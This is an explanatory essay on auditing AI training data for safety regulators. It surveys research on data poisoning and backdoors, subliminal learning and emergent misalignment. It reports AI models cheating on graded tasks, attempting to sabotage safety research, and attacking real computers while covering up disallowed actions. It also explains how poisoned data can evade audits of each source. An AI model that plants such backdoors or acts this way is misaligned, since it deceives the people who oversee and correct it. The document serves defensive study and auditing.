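An auditor who checks each source separately, perhaps by training a small test model on it, can miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset that does almost nothing by itself can plant one when a developer adds clean data.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, so a test of that dataset would have found nothing. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With these added, the student answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

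They propose an explanation based on two features that always appear together in the poisoned data, the number task and the name. Training can link the German tendency to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task, so the German never appears. The clean lists include the task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is:

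L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so only the direction of the change is meaningful.

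The effect also appeared with data that involved no teacher model. The researchers used archaic bird names from an 1838 book, which Betley and colleagues had earlier found could make a model talk like someone from the nineteenth century. Two small models trained on 600 of these examples took on that persona in at most 10 per cent of their answers to Michael. The rate was over 70 per cent for both models after the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, although an inspector would probably not object to either list.

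A third experiment measured misalignment. The poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a task's grading, under a system prompt that asked for a passing grade above all. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that system prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When the poisoned examples made up only 20 per cent of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7 per cent.

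The proportions of a dataset matter as well as its contents. With a fixed total of 30,000 number lists, the German backdoor was strongest when about 30 per cent were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. The European Commission lets developers keep such proportions secret.

It isn't clear how common this is outside the laboratory. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on poisoned data they had made themselves. One model learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples, which the formula doesn't explain. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to their backdoors, but Clarke and colleagues cite a study of subliminal learning in which clean data nearly eliminated the effect. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a model is safer just from knowing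 that its developer mixed in clean data.

### Causes outside the dataset

Two developers could train on exactly the same data and still get models that behave differently. One reason is the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much differences in data matter for safety. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers took models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, using two further seeds. They then tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts each model failed to refuse.

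| What two models had in common | Average correlation between the prompts they failed on |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with a different seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and a different seed | 0.779 |

Changing the seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. A regulator who knew everything about the pretraining data would therefore have learned little about which prompts a particular model would fail on. The data had much more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about 49 per cent of the variation between models (95 per cent interval 12 to 70 per cent). That estimate is rough, but it is a reason to want to know the data.

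The random seed can also change how a model behaves after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

The order of training data can itself affect a model's behaviour. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a small model on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. With two fixed orders, the model reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on new problems. With the same examples in a freshly shuffled order, it reached 0.30 per cent after 5,000 passes. This is a toy problem, and the model trained on its data hundreds of times, whereas language models train on most of theirs about once. But LeDoux also cites a 2021 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which an attacker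 manipulated a model by reordering its data without changing any of it, so an inspector could approve every example and still miss the attack.

In reinforcement learning, behaviour depends on what the developer rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI study that identified the toxic persona, shows that reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment, as can fine-tuning on examples. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. The model became misaligned more broadly and attempted sabotage when researchers used it to help with safety research. The tasks might look ordinary in a description of the training data, because the problem was that cheating earned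 a reward.

System prompts can change a model's behaviour after training. The model that gave misaligned answers 15.7 per cent of the time in Clarke and colleagues' experiment did so only 4.5 per cent of the time under an ordinary assistant prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* found that the models from the educational version of the insecure-code experiment gave some misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, but none under the default prompt. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt, so the model's developer may not know what that prompt is.

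Current disclosure rules barely cover these causes. The table compares what developers must tell the public under the EU and California rules with what Annex XI of the AI Act requires them to keep on file for the European Commission.

| Cause of behaviour | Public disclosure | Private file under Annex XI |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Order of the data | Not required | Not mentioned, though a full description of the training process might include it |
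| Rewards | Some information about where feedback came from, but not what it rewarded | What the model is designed to optimise for |
| System prompt | Not required | Not mentioned |

China's rules don't ask for these details either, but they do require tests of the model's answers, which can reveal a problem whatever caused it.

Adding the seed to a disclosure form would achieve little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the three models agreed with one another barely more than models with different seeds did. Small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic were enough to make them diverge. Adding rewards and system prompts would be more useful, since an auditor can read them and decide what to test.

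### Testing the model that wrote the data

Provenance has an advantage over inspecting content for subliminal learning. If a biased model wrote the data, an auditor may be unable to find the bias by reading the data, but she can test the model. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the source model may still work where filtering fails. The EU form partly supports this by requiring developers to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated their synthetic data.

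Emergent misalignment can also depend on which model wrote the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the educational insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1 with code from two sources. When GPT-4.1 had written the code, the trained model showed no misalignment under the educational prompt. Code written by Claude did not give the same protection. If a summary described both datasets as "synthetic code for teaching security", readers would need a record of which model wrote the code to tell them apart.

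An auditor who knows that several datasets came from one teacher can also look for a trait that nobody has named. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, start from the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills in the data vary. They fine-tune one base model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting changes in its weights. In simplified form, each possible direction of change gets a score:

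score = average change / variance of the change between datasets

Suppose three datasets move a model's weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in a direction that corresponds to loving owls, and by 2, 5 and 8 in one that corresponds to coding skill. The average change is five times larger for coding, but it varies so much between datasets that its score, the mean divided by the variance, is only 0.83. The owl direction scores 150. Egan and colleagues then exaggerate the highest-scoring direction and see what the model starts to talk about. When they tested this on animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

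This method always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. It also requires the datasets themselves and a reliable record of who wrote them. A summary would provide neither, although an auditor could use the names in it to identify which datasets to request.

Testing a source model has its own difficulties. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students often pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to like emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3 per cent of the cases tested, so the auditor has to test for more than the teacher's own trait. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees,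 depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed those preferences, so the auditor may also need the teacher's provenance record.

More basically, a model's name doesn't identify the teacher. In the owl and dolphin experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model with a system prompt. If the auditor tested that model without the prompt, she would find nothing unusual. A provenance record would need to include the prompts used to generate the data, which developers could supply fairly easily if they kept them.

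### How far traits travel between model families

Subliminal learning would be a much smaller threat if it worked only between copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and their theorem applies only when the starting weights are the same. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher did not pick up the teacher's preference for cats, dogs or tigers.

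Tang and colleagues did find such transfer, after running many experiments on small models. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than in every comparison run.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
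| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A different architecture therefore makes transfer through numbers much rarer and weaker, though not impossible. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after so much training that the student got worse at language, which a developer would probably notice. For data like this, I would worry most about a developer training a model on text from a close relative, such as an earlier version of it. The Olmo team's use of Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical pages seems less risky in this respect.

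Traits pass between different models more easily with other kinds of training. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on finished text, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models they tried. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. According to Gisler and colleagues, the filtered text in one of these studies was still somewhat related in meaning to the trait, so a careful reader might have caught it.

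The most troubling result for disclosure is that selecting existing data can change a model's behaviour, even when no teacher model writes any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public collection of about 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs were chosen to encourage either misalignment or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and their text was left unchanged. Training on them increased the chosen trait in several different models, compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

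A developer who used either subset could truthfully name Tulu 2.5 as the source and report the same number of examples. If the EU form required the developer to name the dataset, it would also require a general description of how the developer chose the subset, but a vague phrase about selecting useful examples might be enough. The researchers also developed a method that can detect the hidden trait and often describe it in words, but an auditor would need the selected pairs to use it.

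## Forecasting behaviour from a dataset before training

An auditor who has the training data itself, rather than a summary, can try to predict how it will change a model by reading it, but this is unreliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 fine-tuning datasets. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model scored 86 per cent on the same datasets. Developers can also misjudge their own data. The paper cites an Anthropic finding that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

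### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about the effects of fine-tuning. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular bad behaviour. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

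Each dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten datasets teach one bad behaviour in one subject, such as giving financial forecasts without admitting uncertainty. The researchers kept only examples that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe, so the flaws are fairly subtle. Six datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other sixteen use two real post-training collections, UltraChat and Olmo 3's Dolci, and in ten of these, 10 to 50 per cent of the examples are bad.

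To measure a behaviour, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, exactly one of which shows the behaviour. Every model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A behaviour counts as having emerged if it meets two conditions:

1. The rate of bad answers rose consistently across the questions, by a statistical test at the 5 per cent level.
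2. The average rise was larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

The second condition is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Its threshold is:

threshold = average change after harmless training + K × standard deviation of those changes

The harmless changes come from the six datasets of correct answers. The researchers set K for each model so that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of harmless runs would cross the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The threshold is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 points, so a rise of 1 point doesn't count.

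Excluding the harmless datasets, about 15 per cent of the rises that count are under one percentage point, because some models hardly drift. A forecast on this benchmark can therefore be correct about a change that no user would notice.

### Four signals and how they combine

Chen and colleagues' own forecaster uses four numbers, all available before the model is trained on the new data:

- **α, the behaviour's base rate:** how often this behaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets.
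- **γ, coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes a model towards this behaviour.
- **B, spillover:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 behaviours.
- **b, the starting rate:** how often the model already chooses the bad answers.

To get the coherence scores, a GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches the rest for suspicious patterns, and writes a report of at most 200 words. For the dataset of sycophantic business advice, it reported that nearly every example agreed with the user's premise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the raw examples, then scores the dataset's coherence from 0 to 100. The forecaster averages five such scores.

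Spillover is meant to account for emergent misalignment. A dataset's B correlated with the number of behaviours that emerged after training on it (correlation 0.79).

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, combines the four. It first rescales each signal so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

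probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If all four signals are average, the probability that the behaviour emerges is 12 per cent. This rises to 48 per cent if the dataset is one standard deviation above average on both coherence and spillover, and to 71 per cent if the behaviour is also one that emerges more often than most (α = 1).

The negative weight on γ is a small correction to B and doesn't mean that a dataset is safer when it teaches a behaviour more coherently. B is the largest of the γ scores, so the two are almost duplicates. Removing γ left the forecasts just as accurate.

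### How accurate the forecasts are

Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five most capable ones, using datasets excluded from the fitting. This imitates an auditor using results from older models to judge a new one. The behaviour emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22 per cent.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
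| Leading language models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Leading models that also saw how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

The best directly prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. This is not directly comparable with the 86 per cent in Ye and colleagues' study, because the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to judge whether a rise would exceed a particular model's threshold, which the prompt described in words without giving the number.

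The logistic regression was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a version of the test set resampled so that the behaviour emerged in half the cases. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits, depending on which models and datasets were held out.

Much of this accuracy is possible without the data. A version given only the behaviour's base rate and the model's starting rate still had an AUROC of 0.736. But for a given model and behaviour, that version makes the same forecast for every dataset, so it can't help decide which of two datasets is riskier. When the researchers compared cases within each behaviour, reading the data raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80.

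The forecaster is much weaker at telling models apart. Three of its four signals don't depend on the model, and the fourth has little effect, so the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for models in general.

### What an auditor could do with an alarm

Suppose an auditor uses the forecaster on 1,000 cases, and the behaviour emerges in 22 per cent of them, as in the benchmark. Suppose also that the forecaster is right 69.7 per cent of the time both when the behaviour emerges and when it doesn't.

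| | Behaviour emerges | Behaviour does not emerge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 153 | 236 | 389 |
| No alarm | 67 | 544 | 611 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

About 39 per cent of the alarms are right. That is too few to justify blocking a model or accusing its developer of wrongdoing, but a flagged behaviour is nearly twice as likely as average to emerge. If the auditor can't test everything, she could start with the 389 flagged cases, which make up 39 per cent of the work and include 153 of the 220 problems, or about 70 per cent. She could also ask the developer for its own test results on the flagged behaviours, or for more of the data.

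The absence of an alarm is weak reassurance, because the forecaster misses 67 problems. Alarms would also be less reliable on ordinary data, where problems are probably rarer, because Chen and colleagues designed many of their datasets to cause harm. At a base rate of 5 per cent, only about 11 per cent of alarms would be correct.

### Adding the data's average to the model

Chen and colleagues' forecaster depends on a language model detecting something wrong in the text, so it won't work for subliminal learning, where the data shows no visible sign of the trait. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such datasets, which bias a model towards pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom without mentioning them. GPT-4o predicted none of the effects from the data, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and specified which bias to look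 for.

Their alternative uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while processing text. They run every training example through the untrained-on model and average the activations at the last token:

h = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ

Here n is the number of examples and hᵢ is the activation for example i. They calculate a separate average for each layer. Then they ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations as it answers:

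new activation = old activation + α × h

In this formula, the coefficient α scales the data's influence on the answer. The forecast is the share of answers that name the panda. The method changes no weights and takes about 20 per cent of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
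| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The panda forecast was close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but not that the model's answers would change almost completely, which would matter much more to an auditor. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed. Fine-tuning on the ordinary comparison dataset also cut that rate, to 0.8 per cent, and the method did not predict that either.

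Even the good forecasts may overstate the method's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried scaling coefficients from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor can't know which coefficient will work best before training. Their appendix describes a rule an auditor could use, choosing the largest coefficient at which the model still writes coherently, but they don't report how well a coefficient fixed in advance predicts behaviour on new datasets. For now, the method is better at showing that hidden traits leave a detectable trace in activations than at predicting how large the effect will be.

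### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues' average mixes everything in the dataset together. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, look for one trait at a time. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a short description of a trait is enough to produce its vector automatically:

persona vector = average activation on answers with the trait − average activation on answers without it

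*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows how this works for altruism. Another model rated how altruistic each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.

To screen a dataset, an auditor measures how far its answers point along the vector, does the same for the model's own answers to the same questions, and compares the two. If the dataset's answers average 4.0 on a sycophancy vector and the model's average 1.5, training will probably make the model more sycophantic. The auditor needs the comparison because a dataset full of mild flattery might have no effect on a model that already flatters its users.

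Some evidence suggests that these directions are stable enough to use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they form early in pretraining and still change the model's behaviour after post-training. In experiments with "evil" and sycophantic data, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that movement along a trait's direction tracked how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the trait. That study measured the movement after training, so it supports the idea behind the screening but did not test a forecast. The auditor also has to name a trait before she can look for it.

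### Forecasting the effects of preference training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can find effects nobody thought to look for. It applies to preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to write answers like the chosen one and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones is therefore a good guess at what the model will learn.

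The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusing a request. A feature scores +1 on a pair if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs about dangerous topics, refusal appears only in the chosen answer 100 times and only in the rejected answer 300 times, for an average score of −0.2. If the average for the rest of the dataset is 0.05, the difference is −0.25, and the auditor should expect fewer refusals on those topics.

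When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the preference pairs in Dolci, the forecasts explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9) for effects across the whole dataset. They explained 58 per cent for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

The analysis also showed that some of Dolci's pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests. As predicted, the trained model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests. The same effect appeared in a larger Llama model and two Olmo models. The researchers also correctly predicted that the model would become more sycophantic about physics and invent more web links when answering sensitive questions.

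This is the strongest result of its kind because the data was real and nobody had planted the safety problem. But the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the R² figures don't show how well the forecasts hold for unfamiliar prompts. The figures also describe changes in features, which are harder to interpret than the probability of a specific harm.

### What access each method needs

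| Method | Data needed | Access to the model before training |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate and starting rate only | None | Ability to ask it questions |
| Chen and colleagues' full forecaster | 100 to 200 sample rows, plus the ability to search the rest | Ability to ask it questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Sample rows, if all of them carry the bias | Weights |
| Persona vectors | Sample rows, or all rows to find rare examples | Weights |
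| Bhalla and colleagues | All rows, including the rejected answers | Weights, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations |
| What an EU or California public summary supplies | A description | None |

Every method that takes the dataset into account needs the data itself, not just a description. Someone with only a public summary could run only the forecaster in the first row, and its forecast would be the same whatever the summary contained. A summary can still help indirectly by naming a public dataset that the reader can download. Outsiders could find the unsafe pairs in Dolci because the Allen Institute released the full dataset. But most fine-tuning sets are small enough that developers don't have to name them on the EU form.

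The sample of 4,000 items that China requires comes closer to what forecasting needs, and it has many more rows than Chen and colleagues' agent reads. But the sample is drawn from all the training data, which contains so much more pretraining text than fine-tuning data that a random sample might include hardly any fine-tuning examples. A separate sample from each stage of training would be more useful for forecasting and would add little work.

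An auditor who has the full dataset and the model weights may not need a forecast for a small fine-tuning job, because she could train the model herself and test the result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the panda data in about 42 minutes on one processor, while their forecast took seven and a half minutes. Forecasts would save much more time on large training runs, but nobody has yet shown that these methods work at that scale.

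### What the fine-tuning data leaves out

A forecast can also fail because of what the model learned earlier. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They then fine-tuned the models on the science explanations alone, and the models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Models that had not seen the documents learned the style but did not give this advice.

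Across three such characters and two models, the same fine-tuning data produced the unwanted behaviour in 23 to 93 per cent of answers from models that had seen the documents, and in none from models that hadn't. Testing the models before fine-tuning would not have predicted this, because the rate was zero then as well. The auditor would have needed the earlier documents, and even those might not have been enough. In one case, a second set of documents described another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then also led to whisky recommendations in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

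The starting model also affects which questions bring out bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on chemistry answers and other data. They used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. The activations explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between questions.

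Forecasts also need to account for the training settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Two developers who fine-tune the same model on the same data could therefore need different forecasts if they stop training at different points.

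Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in conversation. When they used their forecasts to remove risky examples from UltraChat, multiple-choice scores improved, but long conversations with GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit. A single misalignment rate can also be an incomplete measure, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same rate on a common test had different patterns of bad behaviour.

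None of these methods has forecast the effects of a full pretraining dataset. Even if one did, later training might make the forecast wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining data affected how often four models misbehaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow, harmful datasets.

Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model writes the answers that it learns from. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how a trait changes in one training step:

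change in trait = covariance(w, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If answers with the trait tend to become more probable, the trait spreads, even if the developer never rewarded it.

A small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The formula tracked this change closely. But calculating w requires the model from after the training step. A developer could therefore use the formula to monitor a run, but an auditor with only the questions and the reward rule could not use it to forecast the result.

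## Tracing behaviour back to data and removing data to limit it

An auditor who failed to predict a fault may still be able to find its cause. If she can identify the training examples that taught a model to help with smear campaigns, for example, the developer can remove them and retrain the model, and she can check whether other developers used the same examples. A regulator could also require developers to exclude certain data from training from the start.

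Developers have their own reasons to look for the causes of model behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic for root-cause analysis after Claude and other systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic found that particular datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

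### Influence functions

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given output or behaviour. The direct way to test one example is to train the model again without it and compare the two models, but testing every example like this would take as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

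change in f if the developer had left out z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- **z** is the training example, and **n** is the number of examples.
- **f** is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer.
- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how z pulled on each weight during training.
- **∇f** shows how f would change if each weight changed slightly.
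- **H**, the Hessian, measures how strongly the whole dataset holds the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, turns the pull of z into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.

A simple example is a model that has one weight, always predicts that weight, and is trained on 1,000 numbers with an average of 5. Its loss on each number is half the squared error, so the best weight is 5 and H is 1. One of the numbers is 9, where the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4. If f is the model's prediction, ∇f is 1, and the formula gives a change in the prediction of −4/1,000, or −0.004, when the 9 is left out. The true change is −0.004004. The estimate is good when one example has little effect on the weights, as it does here. If the dataset held only 2, 4 and 9, the formula would give a fall of 1.33, but the true fall would be 2.

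The calculation is much harder for language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EKFAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before that.

The formula covers only the effect of leaving out a single example and changing nothing else. An auditor might instead want to know what would happen if the developer corrected the example or dropped its whole source. She also has to choose what to measure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this choice with a backdoor that works only in some contexts. Some training examples pair a trigger with a wrong answer, while others contain the same trigger in a harmless context with the right answer. A method that only looks for the trigger would attribute the backdoor to both kinds.

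Different attribution methods can also trace the same behaviour to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer accused of training on pirated medical books could try five methods and report only the one that pointed to other data. The auditor should therefore agree on the method in advance or ask for evidence from retraining.

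### Checking the estimates by retraining

To check an estimate, researchers remove the examples that a method identifies as responsible, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour falls further than it does after removing random examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that its estimates agree strongly with the results of retraining from scratch. Some benchmarks use an easier check, such as the one in *TRAK* (2023), which tests whether a method can find the training abstracts that state a fact the model has just learned. Passing this test shows that a method finds relevant text, but not that the model would have failed without it.

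*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares several filtering methods on data with a known fault. The dataset combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose what to remove | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
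|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | n/a | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EKFAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| A probe for the behaviour | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions found more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples they identified worked only slightly better than removing examples at random. The simplest method worked best for a fault that is visible in the text.

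The researchers then tried the same methods on real data, a sample of about 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training, and most of them failed. For example, the trained model's replies often described users' feelings as valid. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", but removing the 10 per cent of examples ranked as most responsible did not reduce this habit, whichever method ranked them. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. The researchers suspect that post-training often activates an assistant character that the model had already learned from earlier data. Refusing requests was an exception, and removing the right examples did reduce it. The researchers used a small sample and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so full post-training might give different results.

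Attribution is no easier in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small Qwen model and tested whether attribution methods could find the attempts that had taught it. A control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. A developer could therefore report a high attribution score that mostly reflects how much each step changed the model.

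### Matching text with OLMoTrace

An auditor can also search the training data for the words in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows, like entries in a dictionary. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps for 6 trillion tokens.

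*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. From each token that begins a word, find the longest run of text that also appears in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break up words.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the tool found separate matches for her date of birth, her birthplace and her Eurovision win. The user can then open the training documents that contain those words.

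A match shows where the words occur, but not whether the answer would have been different without that document. Her date of birth is probably on thousands of pages, and removing any one of them would change nothing. The tool can also miss real causes. It would find no link between a model's preference for owls and the number sequences that produced it in the subliminal learning experiments. Small edits also make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the long matches into short ones that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

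OLMoTrace works for Olmo because the Allen Institute published its training data. But a commercial developer could build the same kind of index privately and use it to tell a novelist whether her book was in its own training data.

### Tracing faults to post-training examples

Two studies from 2026 traced faults that nobody had planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) first built a tool that searches for odd behaviour by writing prompts, scoring the answers, and reusing features of the worst-scoring prompts. It needs no access to the model's data or weights, so they could use it on commercial models. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13.

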